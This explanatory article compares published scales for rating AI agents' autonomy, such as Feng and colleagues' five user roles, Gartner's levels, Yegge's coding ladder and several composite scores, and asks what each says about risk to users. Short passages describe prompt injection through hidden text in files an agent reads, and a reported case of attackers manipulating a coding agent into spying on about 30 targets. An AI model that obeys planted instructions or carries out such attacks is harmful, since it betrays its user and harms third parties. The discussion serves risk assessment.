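# Rating how autonomous an AI agent is, and what the rating says about risk to users

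## What an autonomy rating measures

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. A person might ask one to clear an inbox, fix a program or buy a train ticket. The agent then works through the steps, sometimes stopping to ask the person for input. An autonomy rating measures how far the agent proceeds without that person's involvement, usually as one level on a short numbered scale.

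Users have reason to want an autonomy rating. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to type a prompt because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

The word "agent" has no standard definition, so it is little help in judging how autonomous a system is. Lassiter and Bent compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind chatbots). A system that checks back with its user at every step barely fits OpenAI's definition but may easily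 fit Anthropic's, as long as the model picks the next step. The broader definition, software that acts through tools towards a goal, covers both and leaves the degree of independence to be measured.

### How an agent acts

A tool is a function that the agent's software can run, such as a web search or a calendar edit. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to Thursday. The agent's controlling software, which is an ordinary program, sends the model the request and a list of the available tools. The model replies with text that contains a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to run it with. Here, the tool is the calendar search and the value is "dentist". The controlling software runs the search and returns the appointment's details to the model, which then replies with a call to the calendar edit. The software runs the edit, which changes the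 user's calendar, and returns the result. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

The model produces only text, so everything it does to the calendar or the mailbox passes through the controlling software. A developer can add a gate there, so that the program shows the draft of an email and waits for a click before sending it. Without the gate, the same model with the same tools sends the email at once. This is an unreviewed action, one that takes effect before any person has seen it.

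The user's request, the calendar entries and any web page the agent opens all reach the model as text, and the model may not distinguish the user's instructions from other people's. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. In March 2025, the company Pillar Security disclosed that hidden characters in configuration files could manipulate the output of two coding assistants, Copilot and Cursor (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*).

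An agent is self-hosted if its controlling software runs on a machine the user manages, and cloud-hosted if it runs on servers the agent's provider manages. The location of the AI model does not affect this classification. An agent on a laptop that calls a model over the internet is still self-hosted, because the program that holds the tools and gates runs on the laptop. Hosting affects which of the user's belongings a mistake can damage and who can stop it.

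### Autonomy, capability and reach

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developers have designed it to run without its user taking part. They treat autonomy as a choice the developer makes. To illustrate this, they describe one agent at five levels, named after the user's role, from operator to observer. At every level, the agent has the same skill, the same model, which can operate a computer, the same tools, and the same desktop shared with the user. It also gets the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The levels differ in how much of the planning, checking and deciding the developer leaves to the user.

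Capability is how well an agent performs its tasks, and it does not determine how autonomous the agent is. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and that a less capable agent can run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

Lassiter and Bent define autonomy differently, as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, an approval gate doesn't change an agent's autonomy, because the agent could have continued without approval. The design definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to install an agent, because the gate determines whether they see an email before the agent sends it. That definition also accounts for settings, so a user who switches the gate off raises the agent's autonomy, even without a new release from the developer.

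Reach is what an agent can read, change, send or spend with the tools and permissions it has. Feng and colleagues use the wider term agency, meaning the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They acknowledge that some people doubt whether software can have true intentions. Reach can be assessed without answering that question.

Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of a user's application and does large volumes of calculations without supervision. They contrast it with an agent that has many tools but deliberately asks its user for feedback, which gives it more agency and less autonomy.

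Autonomy alone does not determine how dangerous an agent is to its user. The calculator agent is the more autonomous of the two, but it can only return a wrong figure or run up a computing bill, and any further damage depends on what the application does with the figure. The agent with many tools might alter a document or pass on a password, and a moment's inattention from its user could be enough to allow it.

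The calculator agent also never stops running. This is persistence, which is easy to mistake for part of autonomy. Persistence is the extent to which an agent keeps running, and keeps memory or access, between requests. An agent can be persistent without being very autonomous. For example, it might watch a mailbox all night but act only when its user approves.

Liu and colleagues separate these properties in ARC, a scoring method for organisations that build their own agents. Autonomy is one of its twelve factors. Two others cover an agent's reach. "Action authority" runs from read-only access to carrying out full transactions, and "system reach" runs from a single internal system to systems belonging to third parties. Persistence is also a separate factor, but it covers only memory. For an individual user, it should also include standing access, because an agent that stays logged in to a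 mailbox can act on messages that arrive overnight.

### What the older scales were built to describe

Numbered levels of automation are much older than AI agents. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles for work such as searching for and recovering objects. Their ten-level scale described how to divide this work between a human operator on the surface and a computer.

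Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have four different levels of automation. An email agent that reads and sorts every message unaided but leaves the sending to its user is highly automated in the first function and barely automated in the last, a difference that a single rating would not show.

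Each step in between shifts control slightly. Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent, writing in VentureBeat, quotes several from the ten-level version used in aviation. At level 3, the computer narrows the options to a few. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out, and at level 9, it informs the human only if the computer decides to. These levels don't depend on what the action is. A ten-second veto window could apply to dimming a cabin light or to shutting down an engine, so Parasuraman and colleagues treated the consequences of an action as a separate criterion for the designer to weigh.

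SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It first appeared in 2014, and its stated purposes include clarifying what role the human driver has, if any, and helping lawmakers decide what a law should cover. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe state if nobody takes over. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

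The levels record the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does. SAE International explains that a driver who ignores the road while Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Similarly, an agent graded by its design that requests approval before sending would keep its grade even if its user clicked "yes" without reading.

SAE International acknowledges that its standard combines two separate matters, what a driving system does and the conditions in which it does it, into one set of levels "for simplicity". Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder technical problem. That is a comparison of difficulty, not danger, but a passenger choosing between the two would also learn little about danger from their levels.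 The standard therefore requires an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 to give both its level and its operating conditions.

An AI agent's reach is partly comparable to the roads and weather a car drives in, but there is no agreed way to state it. Falconer writes in VentureBeat that an agent's road is the entire internet, where websites change overnight. He also describes a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for drones and industrial robots, which assesses human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity on separate axes.

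### Order, distance and risk

Autonomy levels, such as L1 or L5, are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined distances between them. L4 is higher than L2 but not twice as high, and the step from L1 to L2 need not be the same size as the step from L4 to L5. Adding or averaging levels can therefore mislead. If an agent works at L1 when it handles mail and at L5 when it spends money, calling it "L3 on average" describes neither behaviour and hides the L5 spending, which its user most needs to know about.

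SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 3. It also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. The levels can still be ordered by something other than merit. Scales for AI agents, for example, rank agents by how little their users have to do. Readers cannot tell from the definitions alone whether a higher-ranked agent is also better or more dangerous.

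Risk to the user combines the likelihood and severity of harm to the person using the agent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an emptied savings account may well be a larger risk than a one-in-ten chance of a misfiled document. The definition excludes harm to other people, though that harm can be grave. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets, with the agent carrying out 80 to 90 per cent of the attack autonomously. The attackers were the users in that case, so the definition does not cover the harm to their targets.

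### Two invented agents

Agents H and C are invented and don't represent real products. Their specifications are simple enough that readers can check a rating against them by hand.

| | Agent H | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling software | On the user's laptop (self-hosted) | On a provider's server (cloud-hosted) |
| Running time | All day | One task at a time |
| Access | Files, mail and the command line | A browser and one shopping account |
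| Requests for approval | Before it sends or deletes | None before it finishes |

H can use the command line, the text window through which a user can start programs and change settings, so it can do most of what its owner can do on the laptop. It has to ask before sending or deleting anything, but not before doing anything else. It can overwrite a good version of a spreadsheet with a bad one, or install a program, and its user will only find out afterwards. C doesn't have to ask before doing anything. If told to replace a broken kettle, it searches for one, chooses it, pays through the shopping account and reports back after placing the order. If it buys the wrong kettle or too many, nobody will notice until after it has paid.

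C therefore involves its user less than H does, so a scale based only on user involvement would tend to rate it higher. But H has greater reach and persistence. An attacker whose prompt injection got through to C could misuse a shopping account, while one who got through to H would have access to the user's documents, years of correspondence and a means of running programs, with only some actions gated.

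Published guidance differs on whether a top autonomy rating should imply high risk. ARC puts every agent at the top autonomy level into the highest of its three risk tiers, whatever its other scores, so a calculator agent rated L5 would land there too. Feng and colleagues are more doubtful that the top level means greater risk. They imagine an L5 agent that can earn revenue on its own and an L4 agent that first needs a simple approval from its user. They note that a safety framework might judge the L5 agent less safe, although the two carry similar risks in practice because only a single click separates them. Since agents at different levels can be this similar, and a single tool can separate two agents at the same level, it is unclear how much harm a user should expect from an agent when they know only its level.

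## Choose a scale: how published guides define their levels

A level means little without the name of its scale, because two guides can give the same number nearly opposite meanings. In a four-level scale for companies from the advisory firm Gartner (2026), Level 3 agents need a person's approval for every action. The Argentine news site Diario UNO, in a guide for general readers, defines Level 3 agents as those that work continuously without constant supervision.

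The names of levels cause similar confusion. Lassiter and Bent compare three academic scales, each with five levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their scale on how much of the work a system can do alone, from a single task to every task. Morris and colleagues name their levels after the AI's role (tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent), while Feng and colleagues name theirs after the user's. Both of these scales include a "consultant". For Morris and colleagues, it is a Level 2 AI system that contributes only when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues it is the person, and the Level 3 agent does most of the work.

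### Five roles for the user

Liu and colleagues adopted Feng and colleagues' scale for the autonomy factor in ARC. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the technical and safety features of deployed agents, also uses it to classify them. On this scale, an agent moves up a level when its design leaves the user with less to do, as Feng and colleagues' example of the research request on generative AI shows.

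At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers code when the user charts a dataset. It may propose an action unprompted, but it acts only after the user approves. Feng and colleagues consider this level well suited to high-stakes expert work, where a mistake could be costly or have legal consequences.

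At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can change anything in the shared document and take over the agent's work at any time, for instance if the agent starts citing papers that don't exist.

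An L3 agent plans and carries out most of the work, and the user acts as a consultant. For example, if the user sees the plan and asks for the data analysis to wait until they have reviewed the research questions, the agent removes that step. As it works, it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control.

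At L4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. The user can list in advance the actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent chooses the sources and datasets, and stops only if it needs a password, can't get past a failure or needs consent for something consequential. Before it writes the report, it proposes a casual document with bullet points and waits for a yes or no. An L3 agent might instead ask what the user wants the report to contain.

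At L5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the original request into a finished report with code and charts, and works around any obstacle without help. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise intervene. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps. They see a better case for L5 where the agent runs in a closed environment, or where developers can show that human input makes the results worse.

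Two properties change together in this example: how often the agent needs its user, and how much the user can do to step in. In a real product, they can suggest different levels. Suppose a browser agent finishes most jobs without asking the user anything, but its window has a "take control" button. The lack of requests suggests L5, but the definition of L5 excludes any such button, and being able to take over at any point is a characteristic of L2. The definitions don't specify which property decides the level when the two conflict. Feng and colleagues rated OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, L2 and the coding agent Devin L4, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025.

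An agent's level can also depend on whether planning or execution is rated. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani cites an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions in which people made roughly 70 per cent of the planning decisions and Claude did roughly 80 per cent of the execution. Those sessions resemble L1 or L2 when rated by who plans, but look more like L3 when rated by who does the work.

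Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. An agent that checks every step with a second agent could therefore be rated at a low autonomy level without any person being involved. In a consumer rating, "user" has to mean the person whose files or money are at stake.

### Access and approval on the same ladder

Gartner's levels depend partly on what the agent can access and change. Level 1 agents ("observe") have read-only access to defined data sources and show their output, such as a document summary, only to the person who asked. Level 2 agents ("advise") draft emails or recommend actions but can't write to any system, so a person reviews the output and acts on it. Level 3 agents ("act with approval") can write data, send messages and change configurations, with explicit approval required before each action. Level 4 agents ("act autonomously")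 work within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results instead of individual decisions.

Each step up Gartner's scale changes something different about the agent. Level 1 agents provide information, and Level 2 agents make proposals. Level 3 adds write access subject to approval, and Level 4 removes the approval. This suits Gartner's purpose of telling companies which controls to add at each level. Level 1 needs basics such as user authentication and usage logs. Level 2 adds accuracy testing and training in how far to rely on the output. Level 3 adds approval workflows with audit trails, and Level 4 adds continuous monitoring, rapid rollback and "circuit breakers" that halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

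An article on longform.social quotes Gartner analyst Shiva Varma as writing that companies must assess an agent's autonomy level and scope independently, because risk rises with either. By scope he means the range of data, systems and permissions open to the agent. The two overlap, since write access is part of what distinguishes Level 3 from Level 2, but the levels don't account for how much the agent can write to. An agent that edits a shopping list and one that edits a payroll database are both at Level 3 if each needs approval for every change.

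The levels also leave out how much the agent can read. Varma considers the main risks at Level 1 to be data exposure and inaccurate output, and recommends light controls. That seems reasonable for an office agent with access to a few approved folders. But for an individual whose agent reads a whole mailbox and several years of bank statements, data exposure may be the worst possible outcome, and the agent could still be rated at the bottom of the scale.

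Diario UNO's guide has only three levels and lists risks for each. Level 1 covers informational assistants that answer questions or translate documents. They can give false information but take no action outside the chat. Level 2 covers supervised agents that use outside applications to write emails or make appointments after the user confirms. Their risks are misunderstood instructions and accidental leaks of confidential information. Level 3 agents plan, solve complex problems and interact continuously with websites and servers. The guide describes their risks as significantly higher, including unauthorised navigation and breaches of security protocols.

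The three levels are easy to remember, and the warning about the third is plausible. But the guide attributes the classification only to unnamed "specialists" and offers no incidents or measurements to show that risk rises as described. Between Levels 2 and 3, an agent loses its confirmation step, starts running continuously and takes on harder problems, so if Level 3 agents do cause more harm, the guide gives no way to tell which change is responsible. An agent that checks the news all night but can't alter anything also has no obvious level, because it runs unsupervised like a Level 3 agent but does little more than a Level 1 assistant.

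According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues also attach risks to their levels, but the kind of risk changes with each level: over-reliance at Level 1, targeted manipulation at Level 2, one-sided emotional attachment at Level 3 and mass job losses at Level 4. A person choosing an agent therefore can't assume that a higher level means more of the same danger. Job losses also mostly concern people other than the user.

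### Ladders for software developers

Programmers have their own scales, and the best known grades the programmer. Steve Yegge proposed eight levels in early 2026 in a post called "Welcome to Gas Town". Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, lists them:

1. Little or no AI, perhaps code completion and the occasional question to a chatbot.
2. A coding agent in the code editor that asks permission to run tools.
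3. The same arrangement with permissions turned off, which programmers call "YOLO mode".
4. An agent that fills most of the editor, leaving the developer to look at changes to the code.
5. A single agent on the command line, without permission requests, whose changes the developer may or may not read.
6. Three to five such agents in parallel.
7. Ten or more agents, managed by hand.
8. A system the developer has built to coordinate the agents.

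Only the step from Level 2 to Level 3 removes an approval. Most of the other steps change where the agent runs, how closely the developer looks at its work or how many copies run at once. The same agent with the same settings could therefore be rated Level 5 for one person and Level 6 for another. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* separates the first four levels, which cover increasingly sophisticated use of a code editor, from the last four, which cover coding agents. Someone worried about unreviewed actions would draw the line between Levels 2 and 3 instead.

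Level 5 also depends on the developer's habits, because its description includes whether they look at the changes scrolling past. A developer who stops reading the changes moves up Yegge's scale, but a rating based on design, such as Feng and colleagues', would stay the same.

The distances between his levels are uneven too. The developer Marc Nuri suspects that Levels 7 and 8 are four or five steps apart. Fowler also lists eight levels by Bassim Eledath, which begin with code completion and end with autonomous teams of agents. Fowler doubts that either scale is entirely accurate, but finds both reasonable for showing how differently people use AI. Neither scale needs to be more accurate than that unless someone uses it to judge a product.

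Osmani thinks Yegge's ladder combines how far a developer lets one agent go with how well the developer can coordinate many. He puts these on separate axes, agency and orchestration. His "agency" is close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy; they use "agency" for an agent's capacity to act. A developer could have one agent working alone for hours towards a goal, or a dozen agents that each do a small, supervised job. On a single ladder, the dozen would probably count as more advanced even though each agent has less freedom.

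Osmani then offers his own scale, from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at Level 1 it edits files or runs commands but asks before doing anything consequential. At Level 2 it works on a bounded task with the developer nearby. At Level 3 it keeps working until it meets a measurable condition, such as a web page that responds in under a second. At Level 4 several agents work in parallel on separate parts of a job. At Level 5 a managing agent starts work when something triggers it, hands out tasks, checks the results and calls on a person when things go wrong. The first four levels mainly give one agent more freedom, while the last two mainly add more agents. Osmani accepts the compromise of combining these on one scale because orchestration only begins near the top.

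### Advice without levels

Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* judges three AI browsers on usefulness, reliability and ease of use, but doesn't grade their autonomy. It discusses privacy and security separately. The reporter, Nicholas De Leon, asked each browser to book a restaurant, compare laptops and summarise five emails.

His tests still recorded much of what a rater would need. All three browsers asked for his contact details before finalising the restaurant booking. For the emails, ChatGPT Atlas had him log in and then opened the inbox itself. Perplexity Comet asked him to connect the account through a system that gives an app ongoing access. Microsoft Edge's Copilot Mode asked for one-time permission to read a single tab. These arrangements differ more in how long access lasts than in autonomy, so a five-level autonomy rating could easily miss the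 difference.

De Leon also found that requests for permission slow an agent down. Edge needed permission before browsing Samsung's website, and its laptop comparison took six and a half minutes, compared with about two for Atlas. He admired the caution but thought it defeated the purpose of an automated agent.

The article's main safety advice is to log out of email, banking and social media while using the AI features. This reduces what the agent can access but doesn't change how autonomous it is. Readers can follow the advice without knowing any browser's autonomy level, though it doesn't help them compare two products that both need access to their email.

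### What each scale counts

The scales overlap less than their numbering suggests. The entries below cover only what their definitions use to separate one level from another.

| Scale | User's role | Persistence | Tool access | Unreviewed action | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Defines every level | No | No | Partly, through approvals at L1 and L4 | No |
| Gartner | Partly, as reviewer or approver | No | Read-only at Levels 1 and 2, write access from Level 3 | From Level 4 | No |
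| Diario UNO | Confirms actions at Level 2 | Continuous operation at Level 3 | Outside applications from Level 2 | From Level 3 | Planning and complex problems at Level 3 |
| Yegge | Partly, through permissions and attention | No | Loosely, as the agent gets "wider" | From Level 3 | The developer's skill with several agents |
| Osmani | Steers less at each level | Mainly at Level 5, where triggers start work | No | Minor actions at Level 1, more from Level 2 | The developer's skill with several agents |

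None of the five guides treats persistence as a factor of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* records approvals separately from the L1 to L5 rating, which avoids one of the other gaps. Its entries cover which actions need approval, whether one approval applies to all later actions and whether the user can revoke it, all of which can differ between two L4 agents.

Needing a person's help can lower an agent's level on one scale and be required for a higher level on another. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that needs its user more often has a lower level. Mirsky's scale counts capability and runs from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but places them at only L2 on Mirsky's scale because they couldn't reliably recognise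 when a task was beyond them. A low level on this scale should therefore not reassure a buyer, because the agent may carry on when it ought to stop.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects autonomy levels altogether in its criticism of the EU's AI Act and of guidance from the United States and Singapore. It defines a system as autonomous if function calls in the model's text run without a human confirming them first. By that definition, a chatbot and an agent that runs its own calls differ in kind, so placing them on one scale wrongly implies that they differ only in degree. It argues that regulators should examine which calls a developer permits and what limits apply to them.

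This objection accurately describes a single tool call, which either has a gate or doesn't. But most agents have many tools, and a developer may gate some and leave others open. People will want some way to rank these partly gated agents. The objection is better taken as a reason to publish the list of gated actions alongside the level.

### Where agents H and C fall

On Feng and colleagues' scale, H is L4 because it works alone except when it needs approval to send or delete something, which makes its user an approver. C is L5 because it doesn't involve its user until it has finished, so its user is an observer.

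Neither placement is completely certain. An L4 agent should ask for approval before consequential actions, but H can overwrite a spreadsheet or install a program without asking, and either could do as much damage as a deletion. A strict rater might decide that H lacks one of the controls L4 requires, but H wouldn't fit L5 either, because its user has decisions to make. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to identify which actions are consequential, and a person rating the agent has the same difficulty.

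The L5 rating assumes that C doesn't stop to ask the user for help when something blocks it, and that the user can't send it messages during the task. If the shop sends a security code to the user's phone and C stops to ask for it, C is behaving like an L4 agent. If the provider lets the user send a message halfway through ("not the red kettle"), C no longer meets the definition of L5, which lets the user only monitor the agent and switch it off.

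Both agents are at Level 4 on Gartner's scale, because Level 3 requires approval for every action. C pays without approval, and H changes files and settings without it. H asks before sending every message, so it looks like a Level 3 agent to anyone who watches it handle only email. H's owner could bring it down to Level 3 by requiring approval for every change it makes, but it would then ask for approval far more often.

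H and C therefore get different levels on Feng and colleagues' scale but the same level on Gartner's. Feng and colleagues' scale counts H's two gates, while Gartner's doesn't because they are incomplete. Neither scale measures H's greater reach.

### Which scale to use

Feng and colleagues' scale serves a buyer best because it describes what the buyer will have to do. Stating the role, such as "you approve some actions", is more useful than stating "L4", which the buyer would have to look up. The buyer also needs to know which actions those are and what the agent can access, which the scale doesn't cover. Diario UNO's three levels are simpler, but they would put a well-confined shopping agent in the same top group as an agent with access to a user's entire computer. They also suggest a conclusion about risk that the guide doesn't support.

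Which scale suits a developer depends on the job. Someone designing an agent for other people can use Feng and colleagues' scale as a specification, because it lists the controls each level must have, such as a way to transfer control at L2 or an off switch at L5. Someone using coding agents will get more from Osmani's scale, which sets the level for each task instead of each product. He recommends asking how quickly the developer would notice a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it and what would prove the work correct. By those criteria, rewriting a payment system that has strong tests and can easily be rolled back can justify more autonomy than a documentation job where nobody has established the right answer. Yegge's ladder helps developers describe how they work, but it is a poor basis for choosing an agent. It also ranks people, which makes it easy to treat a high level as a badge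 of status, as Osmani warns against doing.

Employers have reason to prefer Gartner's scale because their IT staff can check whether an agent has write access, and because each level comes with controls they can assign to someone. Gartner's case for the scale includes a forecast that 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they find only after incidents. But Gartner sells advice on the subject, and the forecast doesn't show that sorting agents into four levels would prevent these failures.

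The employer must also decide how much of an agent's capability to use. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes rating capability first and then setting an "allowed autonomy level" separately. Its lowest capability level, C1, covers assistants such as market-forecasting tools. It compares C3 agents to junior operators and C4 agents, which can plan in several steps and coordinate tools, to senior operators. The capability rating informs the allowed level but doesn't determine it, so a company can buy a C4 agent and still require approval for each change to its accounts. For an agent like H, that would mean setting up approval for its file edits and installations, as well as its emails, before putting it on an employee's laptop.

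## Combine several factors into one level

Scales based on the user's role leave out an agent's reach and persistence. Some guides include them by scoring several factors, combining the scores into one number and dividing its range into levels. The rule for combining the scores can matter as much as the scores. Changing only the rule can put H above C, below it or level with it.

### The agenticness score

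An online directory of AI tools rates each one for "agenticness", or how independently it can take action. *How Agenticness Works* lists eight factors, each worth 0 to 4 points:

- Action capability: whether the tool can edit files or send emails, or only write text.
- Autonomy: whether it chooses its next step from the context or follows a fixed script.
- Planning and reasoning: whether it can break a goal into steps and order them.
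- Adaptation and recovery: how it handles errors and surprises.
- State and continuity: whether it keeps memory between sessions.
- Reliability: whether it gives consistent results.
- Interoperability: whether it works with other software.
- Safety and observability: whether it has guardrails, permissions, audit trails and human oversight.

The directory adds up the points and assigns one of six levels.

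| Level | Points | Name | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–5 | Reactive Tool | Answers prompts but takes no action of its own |
| L1 | 6–11 | Guided Assistant | Does assigned tasks one step at a time |
| L2 | 12–17 | Adaptive Collaborator | Carries out plans with the user's approval |
| L3 | 18–23 | Domain Specialist | Handles work in one field independently |
| L4 | 24–28 | Autonomous Operator | Manages complex work across fields |
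| L5 | 29–32 | Strategic Agent | Sets its own goals and runs continuously |

Safety controls earn points, so a change that gives users more control over a tool can also raise its autonomy level. Suppose a tool has 17 points and its developer adds an approval step before deletions. If this raises the safety score from 2 to 3, the total reaches 18, and the tool moves from L2, where tools act with the user's approval, to L3, where they work independently.

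A tool with no safeguards can't reach L5, because full marks on the other seven factors add up to only 28. The cut-offs also allow a tool with no points for autonomy to be rated L4, "Autonomous Operator", though this is unlikely in practice because a tool that follows a fixed script probably wouldn't earn full marks for planning.

The directory partly makes up for this with a separate "safety caution" for tools that can do a lot but have weak safety controls. The total can't provide that warning because points for one factor can offset missing points in another.

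### A ninth factor

In Uncaged Minds' *What is Agenticness, anyway?*, the directory's owner describes revising the score in late May 2026. Cline, an open-source extension for a code editor, had the most clicks of 18 coding agents but ranked only fourth by score. The owner looked for something the score left out and added a ninth factor, "operator sovereignty", which is how much control users have over the tool. It covers whether they can read its code, choose their own model provider or host it themselves. The addition raised the maximum score to 36, the figure also given in a June 2026 registry entry, *Agentic.ai Directory MCP server*.

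The revision also tightened the test for adaptation and changed how the directory scores reliability. Afterward, Cline and Windsurf tied for first with 19 points. Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenHands and Droid each had 18. Devin had 14, Aider had 7, and v0 came last with 4.

Cline's 19 points include 3 for sovereignty, while Cursor's 18 include only 1. Without that factor, Cursor would lead 17 to 16. Cline therefore ranks higher because of who controls the software, which has little to do with how far it acts alone. An agent that people can host themselves would outscore an otherwise identical one that only its provider can run.

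The reason for the revision is questionable too. Clicks show which tools interest people, and *How Agenticness Works* states that agenticness is not a quality rating. If a rater keeps adding factors until the popular products rank first, the score will increasingly measure popularity. The owner expects to add a tenth factor eventually. EY's *The six dimensions of AI agents* (2026) is also meant to measure agenticness, but it uses six factors.

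The owner admits that Devin's score is wrong and thinks 17 or 18 would be fairer, because the automated evaluation used the maker's marketing pages instead of the technical documentation. Aider scored low partly because its option to test its own work and retry is off by default, so a user who turns it on has a more independent agent than the score indicates. A single total can't reflect such settings. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry instead gives a range from L1 to L4, depending on the mode.

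The post gives no cut-offs for the 36-point version. Under the old cut-offs, the top seven agents would be L3. If the cut-offs rose in proportion to the new maximum, L3 would begin at 20.25 points and all seven agents would be L2.

### Multiplying: the AAI Index

Multiplying the factors makes it harder for a strong score to hide a weak one. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses this approach to track progress from fixed automation (AAI-0) to artificial general intelligence (AAI-4) and then superintelligence. It scores ten factors from 0 to 1: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, tool use, self-revision, coordination, physical action, the accuracy of the system's predictions and economic throughput. The autonomy score is based on how many actions the system takes without interruption, up to a cap. If the cap is 50 and the system takes 25 actions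 in a row in every test, its raw score is 0.5.

The AAI Index is the weighted geometric mean of the ten scores:

AAI Index = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

Each x is a factor's score, each w is its weight, and W is the sum of the weights. Most factors have a weight of 1, but self-revision has 1.5 and physical action 0.5. A system that scores 0.8 on nine factors and 0.1 on self-revision has an index of about 0.59. An ordinary weighted average would give it about 0.70.

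If any factor with a positive weight scores 0, the whole index is 0. This penalty is severe because an agent can have an ability and still score 0 for it. Chojecki calibrates each factor against a baseline, such as a well-tuned agent, and anything at or below the baseline scores 0. He gives physical action no weight when rating software agents, because otherwise they could all get an index of 0 for lacking a body.

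Self-revision causes the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 score 0 on self-revision by definition, so a fixed script and an agent that plans and uses tools both have an index of 0. H and C would also have an index of 0, since nothing in their specifications lets them improve themselves.

Chojecki assigns a system the highest level for which it passes every test, or "gate". AAI-2, for instance, requires scores of at least 0.6 for autonomy and 0.5 for planning, along with evidence that the system has improved itself for at least seven days. Some gates depend on changes in the index, but a high index can't make up for a failed gate.

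### Weighing impact, autonomy and tools

The AAI Index measures ability. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, combine autonomy with potential harm instead, to help financial institutions decide how closely to supervise their agents. Their Degree of Autonomy framework uses this formula:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the greatest potential harm from a wrong or manipulated output, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of points for the agent's tools: 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes, and 5 for each that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible R is 38. Agents with an R of at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, the highest risk tier, those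 with at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

The cap prevents a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. It has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Without the cap and the weights, adding its tool points to impact times autonomy would give 32, close to the scores of the riskiest agents. With them, it gets 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

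Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tools can't take an agent from zero to Tier 2, since they contribute at most 8 points. They conclude that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but it can if the agent is already close to the next one. The simulated agent that appraises collateral gets 12.6 points from an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, and its tools add 3.2. The total of 15.8 puts it in Tier 2, which it wouldn't reach without the tools. Sixteen tools that only read internal data would have added the same 3.2 points.

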